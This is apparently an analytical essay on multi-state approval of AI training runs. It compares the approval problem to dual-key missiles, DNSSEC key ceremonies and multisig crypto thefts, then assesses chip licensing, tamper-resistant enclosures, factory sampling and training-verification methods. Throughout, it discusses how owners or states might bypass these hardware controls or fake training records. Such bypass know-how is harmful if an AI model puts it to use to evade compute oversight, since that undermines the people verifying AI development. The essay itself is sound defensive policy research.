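The Thor missiles in Britain are the closest historical parallel to a veto between states. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the United States stationed 60 of them there under an agreement signed in February 1958. Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the nuclear warheads. A launch required a joint decision by the two governments, which would send their orders down separate chains of command. An RAF officer's key started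 the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. In the terms used for chips, this was a 2-of-2 rule, which gave each government a veto.

Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have made the American veto much stronger. But preparing a missile would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where the warheads were, and British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A missile with its warhead attached could be ready in 15 minutes. In May 1960 the military got permission to keep the warheads on the missiles. A memo to US Secretary of State Christian Herter had objected that America's "exclusive custody" would then amount to holding one of two firing keys, and that Britain could claim the same.

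The two keys were also less separate than they looked. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently with the aim of improving it.

Twigge and Scott conclude that the British veto was firmer than the American one. The Thor missiles never received permissive action links, so British crews could perhaps have armed them in a crisis without American permission. An American attempt to launch without the British was almost inconceivable, because only one American took part in the procedure. Each government had one key, but Britain also had the missile, the site and nearly all the staff. A state that trains a model in its own data centre would have the same advantage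 over foreign approvers.

The American key was needed to launch the missiles but not to prepare them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of RAF Bomber Command brought 59 of the 60 missiles to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities. Similarly, a state could assemble the chips, data and staff for a large training run while it waited for signatures, and could then start quickly if it decided to proceed without them.

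The last Thor missiles in Britain left service in August 1963. The British and American governments never had to decide whether to fire one, so there is no record of what either would have done if the other had refused.

### The key to the internet's root zone

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check that an answer is genuine. Each signature depends on one higher up, and the chain ends in a single key for the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA service.

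IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that stores the private key. Each of the two sites, in Virginia and California, has its own seven officers. Seven other people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and any five of them can recover it. All these holders must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The holders of the recovery shares must prove once a year that they still have them.

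The policy gives every officer's smartcard the same PIN and publicly states it. This resembles the alleged eight zeros, but it does little harm because an intruder would still need the cards, which are in locked boxes inside safes in a guarded building.

The officers normally meet every three months for a "key ceremony". One of them explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that each officer has a physical key to one of the inner boxes and watches the whole procedure, checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*, the public can read the scripts and logs of each ceremony, as well as reports by independent auditors.

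This is probably the best-documented quorum in the world, but the officers have an easier task than approvers of AI training would. They may use the key only to sign the root zone's own short list of keys, which anyone can inspect afterwards. They have to judge whether everybody followed the script, without having to predict whether what they sign will turn out to be dangerous.

Each signature lasts at most 21 days, and a normal ceremony produces enough for three months. If they ran out, computers that check signatures would start rejecting genuine answers and lose access to much of the internet. As with chips whose rules expire, if no quorum could meet, the system would shut down.

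### When the key holders could not travel

The pandemic brought that default close. On 31 March 2020, IANA's head, Kim Davies, told network operators that some participants had withdrawn from the April ceremony, others could not get flights, and he had little confidence of reaching the normal quorum (Davies, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, 2020). ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) warn that without a successful ceremony, signature checks would fail from July. ICANN had also postponed an earlier ceremony because a safe would not open (The Register, 2020).

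ICANN's board approved a series of fallback plans. It preferred a normal ceremony, then one with only the American officers, then one run entirely by staff near Los Angeles. If all three failed, ICANN would stop signing the root zone and urge operators around the world to switch off their checks, with a high risk of widespread outages.

ICANN used the staff-only plan, with seven people in the building. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that outside holders sent their credentials separately to different employees and followed the ceremony remotely. Four holders did this, according to Kühne on RIPE Labs, a website run by Europe's internet address registry. The participants also produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

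The credentials were still valid, but the people presenting them now worked for the organisation that the outside officers were supposed to keep in check, and the equipment could not detect the difference. ICANN's board recognised that this could weaken trust and relied on live video, an outside auditor and the officers' cooperation to limit the damage. These measures worked among people who all wanted the ceremony to succeed. In a scheme among rival states, a similar emergency procedure would let the host bypass a veto, but without such a procedure, a travel ban could shut down chips.

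Replacing the root key has also been slow. Wessels and Arends (2026) recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN delayed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because some systems seemed not to have the new key. The pandemic then disrupted plans to replace the key every three years, and ICANN had to abandon a key generated in 2023 because support for the hardware protecting it was ending. It generated another in 2024 and published it in January 2025. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, and there were reports of problems on some systems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (JPRS, 2026). Replacing an approver's key on AI chips around the world could involve similar delays, and some owners might not want the new key.

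### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Shared cryptocurrency wallets are technically closest to the proposed chip check. Software counts the digital signatures on a request and carries it out if there are enough, without involving a guard or official.

Ronin is a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, withdrawing money from its main store of funds required signatures from five of nine "validators". Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. Attackers broke into the company and gained control of those four keys. They obtained the fifth signature through an arrangement that had let Sky Mavis sign for a community organisation. The arrangement had ended months earlier, but nobody had revoked the permission.

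The attackers took about $620 million, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. Sky Mavis noticed only six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds.

The signature check worked as designed. The rule was meant to force an attacker to compromise five validators, but a break-in at one company was enough because of who held the keys and who could sign for whom. Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement to eight of nine, which makes a similar theft harder but also lets any two validators block every withdrawal.

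An approval scheme among states could gradually develop the same problem. A small state that lacks the staff to review training runs might let an ally's technical agency handle its signatures. The list of approvers would stay the same and the chips would still accept the signatures, but fewer states would be deciding independently.

### Bybit: genuine signatures on the wrong request

On 21 February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing the signers' keys. They had tampered with the outside software that displayed the transfer request. Several authorised people, including the chief executive, approved what appeared to be a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the message they signed gave the attackers control of the sending wallet. The FBI again blamed North Korea. Bybit discovered the theft the same day but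 could not reverse it.

Adding signers would have helped little if they had all relied on the same display, just as adding approvers helps little when they all read the same misleading safety report.

Approvers of AI training would be especially vulnerable to this kind of deception because the digital fingerprint of a training program looks like a random string of characters. To check that a fingerprint matches the program it reviewed, each approver would have to compute the fingerprint from that program, using its own software on its own machines. If all the approvers used a website provided by the developer, one compromised page could mislead every government at once.

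### Valid signatures and informed consent

A quorum proves that enough keys signed a message. The signatures count as consent only if the key holders are independent, know what they are signing and are willing to sign it. Every signature at Ronin and Bybit was valid, but Ronin's key holders were not independent and Bybit's did not know what they were signing.

Coercion would be even harder to detect, because a key holder who signs under threat produces the same signature as one who signs freely. The risk is greatest when the state that wants the training run can reach the holder, the holder's family or the device that stores the key. Keeping keys abroad would reduce that risk, though governments might not want to entrust their vote to an office in another country.

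To help counter both deception and coercion, the chips could require approvers to sign twice, several days apart, before the run starts. An approver that discovered a false display or escaped a threat in the meantime could withhold its second signature. Letting approvers cancel their first signature instead would be weaker, because the owner of the chips could block the cancellation. A second round would not help if the approver was still under threat or still looking at the same false display.

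### One object or many chips

The comparison with training compute breaks down because each of these systems guards a particular object or account. Someone who could not get the signatures for Ronin's funds could not take the same money from another account, and a copy of the root zone signed with a different key would fail the checks on other people's computers. But a developer refused permission for a training run can run the same program on other suitable chips and get essentially the same model.

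Thor comes closer to this situation than the other shared-key systems. The American key controlled 60 missiles, but Britain also had its own bombers and nuclear weapons. Twigge and Scott note that the head of Bomber Command had practical control of the British arsenal because the weapons had no permissive action links (PALs). The United States could therefore veto a Thor launch but could not stop Britain from attacking with its own nuclear weapons.

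The systems also differ in who checks the signatures. Thousands of computers with different owners check a cryptocurrency transfer or an answer from the root zone, so a thief who alters one of them gains little. An AI chip would check its own approval in a building owned by the party asking for permission. That party could take the chip to a laboratory and spend months looking for a way to make it skip the check.

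## Making chips refuse unapproved work

An owner can ignore a vote if its chips can compute without the approvers' signatures. Engineers therefore have to make the chip's computing circuits depend on the signature check, and protect the check from tampering by someone with a laboratory and plenty of time. Published designs put the check in the chip's existing firmware, in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, or in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure.

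### From signature to computation

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each protected circuit stores a usage allowance, the number of operations it may still perform. The allowance is zero when the power comes on. The circuit generates a random 128-bit number (a nonce), which the owner sends to the issuer of operating licences. The issuer signs the nonce with a private key and returns the signature as the licence. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer permanently built into it. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount. Each operation lowers it by one, and at zero the circuit locks until another licence arrives.

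Because the nonce is new each time, an owner cannot reuse an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work, but the change would be modest. Each approver would sign the same nonce together with a description of the run, and the circuit would count the valid signatures. Nobody can replace public keys that are part of the circuit. This stops an owner from swapping the keys, but it would also stop the approvers from cancelling a stolen key or admitting a new member on chips that had already left the factory.

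Governments could not vote on every nonce, because if 25,000 chips had 10,000 protected circuits each, every renewal would involve 250 million of them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed AI agents, separates a slow process that decides on a budget from a fast one in which the chip meters its own use offline. For a training run, the approvers could similarly decide once, and their servers would then answer the chips automatically until the approval expires. The servers would have to be available throughout, since any chip that lost power would restart with an allowance of zero. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training of its Llama 3 model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. The signing keys would also be easier to steal, because they would be on a server in constant use instead of locked in a safe.

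Random nonces have to leave the data centre, so they can't be used if licences reach an isolated site over a one-way link. Petrie also describes circuits that combine a serial number with a count of the licences used so far. In principle, the issuer could predict the next value and sign it without receiving anything from the chip.

An allowance measured in operations does not expire on a date, so an owner could leave a licensed chip idle and save its allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne would counter this with usage reports or a secure clock. But the clock has to keep correct time while the owner controls the power supply. The chip also needs a reliable record of how much it has used, because an owner who could restore an earlier state could use the same allowance twice. Researchers are working on both problems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Keyfort, a 2026 system that adds timekeeping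 and protection against such resets to the secure areas of an open processor design.

Mathematics secures only the signature check. An owner cannot forge a licence if the private keys stay secret and nobody finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind the signatures. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it for the type of signature in Petrie's main design, so Petrie wants some of the circuits to use other methods. The chip's engineering determines whether a failed check stops the chip and whether the owner can bypass the check.

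### Offline licensing in firmware

Offline licensing is the quickest design to introduce. It needs no network connection because the owner can deliver the licence by any route. Ansari reports a version from RAND, a US research institute, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel On Demand, a service that unlocks extra features in processors customers have already installed, is a commercial precedent.

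The cluster of 25,000 chips that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in four months would take about 33 years at 1% of normal speed. But an owner of 2.5 million unlicensed chips running at 1% would still have the equivalent of 25,000 chips at full speed, if it could link them all.

An earlier paper by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), estimates that a firmware update could enable licensing on existing chips within a year, provided the chips have certain fairly common security features. These include secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection, which blocks a return to older versions.

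Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can bypass the approvers' quorum by issuing new firmware that omits the licence check. A government that could compel the manufacturer to sign such firmware could remove the check from any chip, including those in its own country.

Firmware licensing is also weak against physical attack, because it depends on a single check in one place. According to Ansari, RAND found that the security features of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, do not protect the chip's operation from someone who can physically interfere with it. Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where customers share machines they never touch. The security blog Unmitigated Risk records physical attacks in 2025 and 2026 that exposed secret keys in commercial trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor that can also sign reports about the software inside). Gloria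 Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that the designers of these environments mainly wanted to keep out hostile software, whereas under a treaty the inspected party has the chips in its own building.

The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, and a licence could set a maximum count. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter computation but also the easiest to defeat, because Nvidia made the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. It might be good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative domestic companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open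 problem for all such mechanisms.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of "security blocks". Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data, and checks its own licences. If an attacker disables a few blocks, the remaining ones still make the overall computation fail. To use the chip, the attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the working circuits beside them.

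The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that protection against electrical interference and leaked signals takes up considerable space, and each block would need some of this protection. If a realistic block were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would occupy 5% of the chip, though a designer could use fewer. Ansari also notes that the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no single protective boundary around them.

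An attacker would have to repeat a physical alteration thousands of times to defeat ten thousand identical blocks, but could bypass them all by exploiting a single logic error, because every copy contains it. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed types of block on each chip and keeping their logic simple enough to formally verify.

One of these types uses no cryptography. The block and the licence issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After 100 licences, up to half of the bits are no longer secret. Petrie calculates that an attacker would then need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake a licence, or roughly a year at one guess per second. This estimate is too high if the block selects new bits after every wrong guess. For each bit, the attacker then has a one-half chance of already knowing it and otherwise guesses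 it correctly half the time. The average chance of success is (3/4)⁵⁰, or one in 1.8 million, which reduces the expected time to about three weeks. The attacker would still have to repeat this for every block.

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal for the design. But such a state is one of the most important adversaries in an approval scheme among governments.

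### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor can run its checks outside the AI chip. In the version that Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the chip, so it can block them without depending on the chip's internal design. They think the most promising location is the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the data centre, because another manufacturer could supply a modified one.

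A guarantee processor is more adaptable than Petrie's blocks, whose keys are permanent, because the approvers can update both its rules and the list of approvers. Each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, so an owner cannot delay an update past the current licence's expiry.

The enclosure protects the processor and its connection to the AI chip. Its walls could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills through it. Sensors would detect the change and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by sending a destructive voltage through it, before the intruder could tamper with the check. A battery would keep the sensors working if the owner cut the power.

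Heat makes such an enclosure difficult to build. A current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that carries the heat away has to cross the protective boundary. Technicians also cannot open the enclosure for repairs without triggering it. Putting a whole rack of chips in one enclosure would simplify installation, but a single breach would then give access to all of them, and failed chips would have to stay inside. The guarantee processor must also keep up with the traffic. Based on Petrie and Aarne's figures, encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

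Banks and other organisations have long kept cryptographic keys in similar enclosures. In April 2025, four devices made by IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the main US standard for such equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

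That cost matters because a frontier run needs so many chips. If opening an enclosure costs $10,000, a state could open 25,000 of them for $250 million, a small sum for a national AI programme. At $1 million each, it would need $25 billion. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software could bring the cost per chip close to zero, since the same exploit would work on every chip.

Ansari considers the enclosure easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but also a single point of failure. For international agreements, Ansari prefers it to the other available designs.

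### Costs, timelines and prototypes

The estimates below come from supporters of the designs. The 5% figure for a built-in guarantee processor is Aarne and Petrie's illustration of an acceptable overhead, and nobody has measured it.

| Design | Claimed cost | Claimed time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | No new hardware | Up to a year on suitable chips |
| Embedded off-switches | About 0.5% of chip area for 10,000 blocks | Several years, with a new generation of chips |
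| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | $10 million to $100 million for development | 2 to 4 years |
| Guarantee processor built into new chips | Perhaps 5% of the chip's cost | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last range combines two of Petrie and Aarne's estimates: one to four years for manufacturers to add the processor to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for frontier work. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. Until then, developers could train on older chips without the mechanism. Ansari cites other researchers' similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

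Under Petrie and Aarne's plan, the development budget of $10 million to $100 million would go toward a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that someone has opened it. The full, self-disabling device would be a separate project if promising approaches emerge.

Working versions of some parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that measures a chip's power use in detail but does not control the chip. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a small security processor, released in 2026, for embedded products. It is much slower than an AI chip, but most of its design is open for others to study. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded programme to develop verification hardware for AI chips.

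### Who designs the lock

A chip that resists every attack by its owner may still contain a backdoor put there by its designer. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A state that helped design a chip's enclosure could likewise make it vulnerable to a technique known only to its own laboratories. Backdoors are a greater worry in physical defences than in software, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure is secure.

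Attestation requires the parties to trust the chip manufacturer as well. A chip signs its reports with a secret key, and the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify keys could produce convincing reports for chips that do not exist. An auditor inside the factory could watch the manufacturer, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

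Open designs help because any government can examine them. Gloria Z names several, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some are already in commercial products. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Infrared images of a finished chip can rule out large hidden blocks of memory, according to bunniestudios, but ruling out a few extra bytes is harder. The same author expects that it could take more than a decade for the open-source chip industry to become strong enough to produce economically competitive processors.

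Governments that do not trust each other's designs could each build their own version of the same part. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, that locks if the processors' outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Duplication might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

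Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an intruder would have to defeat both.

Requiring the outputs to match is a 2-of-2 rule, which gives each bloc an unintended veto. If one bloc's processor had a hidden trigger that made it produce wrong outputs, that bloc could lock the other's chips at any time. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk and also describe a version with three processors, in which agreement between any two is enough. That protects against one faulty or sabotaged processor, but two blocs would still need someone to make the third.

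Each bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have the rival build the guarantee processor too, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the builder shut down its rival's chips.

### Sampling at the factory

Once the parties agree on a design, they must make sure factories build it. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc be present at the factory, that an international body authorise any switch to making a different chip, and that a separate organisation test every guarantee processor. Allocating batches to testing centres and customers at random would keep a corrupt insider from choosing where a bad batch goes.

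Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for much more thorough tests. They would try to trigger the self-disabling mechanism and photograph the chip's internal structure to compare it with the design.

If inspectors test a fraction p of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. (Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula in a footnote as the chance that inspectors pick none.) If inspectors test one in 1,000 devices and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Testing three in 1,000 would raise it to 95%.

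Sampling works best against cheating that involves many devices, as a large training run would. If 25,000 devices were compromised, inspectors who tested one in every 1,000 would almost certainly pick at least one of them. If only 100 were compromised, the chance would be below 10%. A small number of compromised devices could be enough to smuggle a finished model out of the controlled system, but not to train a frontier model.

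Sampling a compromised device only helps if the test can detect the flaw. If there is a 50% chance that the test can detect this type of flaw at all, the overall probability of detection in the first example falls from 63% to 32%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could save money by photographing only some of the sampled chips. If they photographed one in ten, and only the photographs could reveal the flaw, they would have less than a 10% chance of finding it among 1,000 compromised devices.

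Only a review of the design itself could find a flaw in the agreed design. Every chip would contain the flaw and still match the drawings, so inspectors could test the factory's entire output without noticing anything wrong.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance does not need to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The more serious danger from states is a flaw inserted at the factory. Ansari therefore proposes that the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence if a state cheats. This standard is like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material.

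Tamper-evident hardware would probably be simpler and quicker to build because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use at nuclear sites, which they estimate would take two to ten person-years of work. They caution that people have defeated some older seals, but defeating the seals across a large part of a data centre unnoticed would be much harder than defeating a single seal.

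Even self-disabling devices would need inspection at first. Aarne and Petrie want a register of each device's owner and location, so that inspectors could choose devices at random and check them for damage. Because an unpowered chip is easier to tamper with, the devices could log every period without power, which the owner would have to explain. The parties could do without a register only if the hardware were perfectly tamper-proof, always blocked violations and faced no competition from uncontrolled chips.

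Under Ansari's standard, chips would no longer reliably refuse unapproved work, because a chip with a broken seal can keep computing. A self-disabling chip that works as intended stays locked whatever its owner decides. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what a state has already done. For a promise about future runs, they want self-disabling chips, since a state that openly abandons an agreement has no reason to care about a broken seal.

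Self-disabling chips would be the better choice if they worked equally well against everyone, but a state that secretly found a way around them could keep training while its rivals' chips stayed locked. Petrie and Aarne expect states to be able to defeat today's best enclosures, so tamper-evident hardware with regular inspection is the more realistic standard for the next few years. Under that standard, "no run without consent" depends on compliance. In a four-month run, inspectors would have to find the tampering, and other states would have to act on it, before the run ended and the developer could copy the finished weights.

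## Matching the approved run to the run that takes place

Even if a chip never skips its signature check, the check shows only that the approvers signed a description of a run, and the actual run may differ from that description. The scheme therefore needs a commitment to the code and data before the run, a count of operations during it, and a record that others can check afterwards.

Current rules require much less. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies may not even track the exact compute they use in training.

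*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking a developer's declared uses of compute and checking that there are no undeclared ones. An approval scheme needs both checks, because a developer could run the approved program on part of a data centre and something else on the rest.

### Committing to code and data

A digital fingerprint, or hash, commits a developer to a file without revealing it. For a large data set, the developer can hash each item, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until only one hash, the Merkle root, is left. To prove later that an item belongs to the set, the developer shows only the hashes along one branch, about 30 for a set of a billion items.

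In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed combining everything that defines a run in one value:

C = H(H(procedure) ‖ root of the data ‖ root of the starting weights)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The procedure includes the model's structure and how it learns. If approvers signed C and a FLOP limit, the developer could not later change the procedure, the data or the starting weights without producing a different C.

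A matching fingerprint shows that the developer is using the program it submitted, but not what that program does. The match therefore provides little assurance if the approvers never examined the program or, like the signers at Bybit, saw a false description of it.

The starting weights matter because a developer could begin with a model it had already trained and leave that earlier compute out of the count. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short random seed using an agreed formula, so that a verifier could regenerate them. The basic design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixes the starting weights but does not yet prove where they came from.

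Committing to the data in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and those attempts don't exist when the approvers sign. The developer could instead commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, which together should determine the attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem, and reinforcement learning is increasingly important for the most capable models.

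### Saved checkpoints and partial replay

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to check a run after it has finished. The developer saves the weights at intervals (checkpoints) and records which training examples it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. Small rounding differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the saved weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments.

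Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work that a developer had outsourced. They assumed that a cheat would want to use fewer resources than honest training requires, and their analysis suggested that making a false record would require at least as many. But later researchers found ways to make false records that passed the original check.

An approval scheme has a more difficult opponent because, as Shavit notes, a state hiding a forbidden run already has the true record of it and might pay double the cost of training to produce a convincing false one. Shavit's design therefore collects evidence that the developer does not control. At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and saves a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer must later account for those weights with a "training transcript" that contains the data,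 settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then replay parts of the transcript.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of visiting every one. For a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, Shavit estimates that sampling 60 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For an owner with ten million chips, inspectors would need to sample about 6,000 a year. These figures apply to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, because weights saved before a run reaches the limit aren't evidence of a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to set their own target below the legal limit and sample more chips.

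Shavit acknowledges that the known replay checks are rules of thumb without a proof of security. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheater would not know which tests a false transcript had to pass. But rival states would want to know exactly what a monitoring system does before they let it into their data centres.

Replay can be combined with tests that need less compute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes several that a verifier could run on every segment, keeping replay for a small sample. However, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found that fabricated runs built from genuine training statistics passed every statistical detector they tried, and that only replay caught them.

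Random sampling works here as it does for devices at the factory. If 10% of the segments are false, replaying 22 gives the verifier a 90% chance of picking at least one false segment. If 1% are false, the same chance requires replaying 230. The developer must commit to the record before learning which segments the verifier will choose. Nguyen and colleagues propose selecting the segments with a random number generated after the commitment.

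The largest models tested had 500,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained its own model for comparison, while the replay itself took little compute.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar system for outsourced training, in which a committee replays random parts of a run and the contractor gets paid only if all of those parts pass. But the customer first publishes the initial model, the data and the training settings, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to agree to.

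Ansari rates proof of training as "requires R&D". Baker and colleagues describe a harder version of the spoofing problem, in which someone designs code and data to fool a partial replay. They list detecting such code and data among the open challenges.

### Counting operations across many chips

Counting the operations on one chip is much easier than working out how many went into a model. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre to serve users and 20% for training, when all of it is training one model. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their training.

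In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processors count every operation that could have influenced a piece of data:

1. Each chip powers off to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then starts a session with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. The processor adds each operation on its own chip to that session's count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its list of all the sessions it knows about and their counts.
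4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own list. If it already knows a session, it keeps the higher count.

The compute behind a result is the sum of the counts on the list, which has a separate entry for each chip. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, it gets the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

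Data from outside the cluster is a weak point, because what looks like ordinary training data could contain the results of an earlier run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check where the data came from, or that the processors could reject unexplained data until it had existed for several months. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the nine delays between runs would add 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30). Honest developers would face the same delay whenever they wanted to use large amounts of recent data that no auditor had checked.

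The count can also miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts to generate useful training examples.

To enforce rules about the kind of computation, Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare a compute graph, which lists the operations and the data each one uses. The guarantee processor would recompute random parts of the results to check the declaration. With a static declaration, the approvers can examine the complete graph before the run. A static declaration does not work for mixture-of-experts models, because they send each piece of text through only a few specialised parts of the network, and the route depends on the data. The developer would have to declare those operations as they happen, and the approvers could only agree beforehand on the rules that the declarations must satisfy.

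Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of declarations every second, so the processors would have to summarise them during the run. Nobody has built the full system, and Ansari rates on-chip metering, too, as "requires R&D".

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires someone to run the developer's code on the developer's data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that it carried out a training step correctly without revealing the code or the data. The obstacle has been the computational overhead, which Baker and colleagues report is an estimated 500,000 times or so the training itself.

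Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to avoid this overhead by proving only random samples of the work. The developer first publishes the commitment C. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results, and an auditor-controlled device hashes the traffic between servers. This gives the auditor independent evidence that the computation took place. Once the hashes are final, the auditor picks random training steps. The developer repeats them on its own chips and proves that sampled numbers from each step are consistent with the hashes and the approved procedure. Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP and is valid only if the total is within the approved limit.

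For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, the estimated overhead is 2% to 10%. Most of it comes from forcing the chips to produce exactly the same result every time. The measured slowdown from this was 1.6% to 8.2%, but on a model with seven billion parameters running on eight chips. The rest of the overhead is projected. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, so auditors would mostly ask for proofs of smaller pieces.

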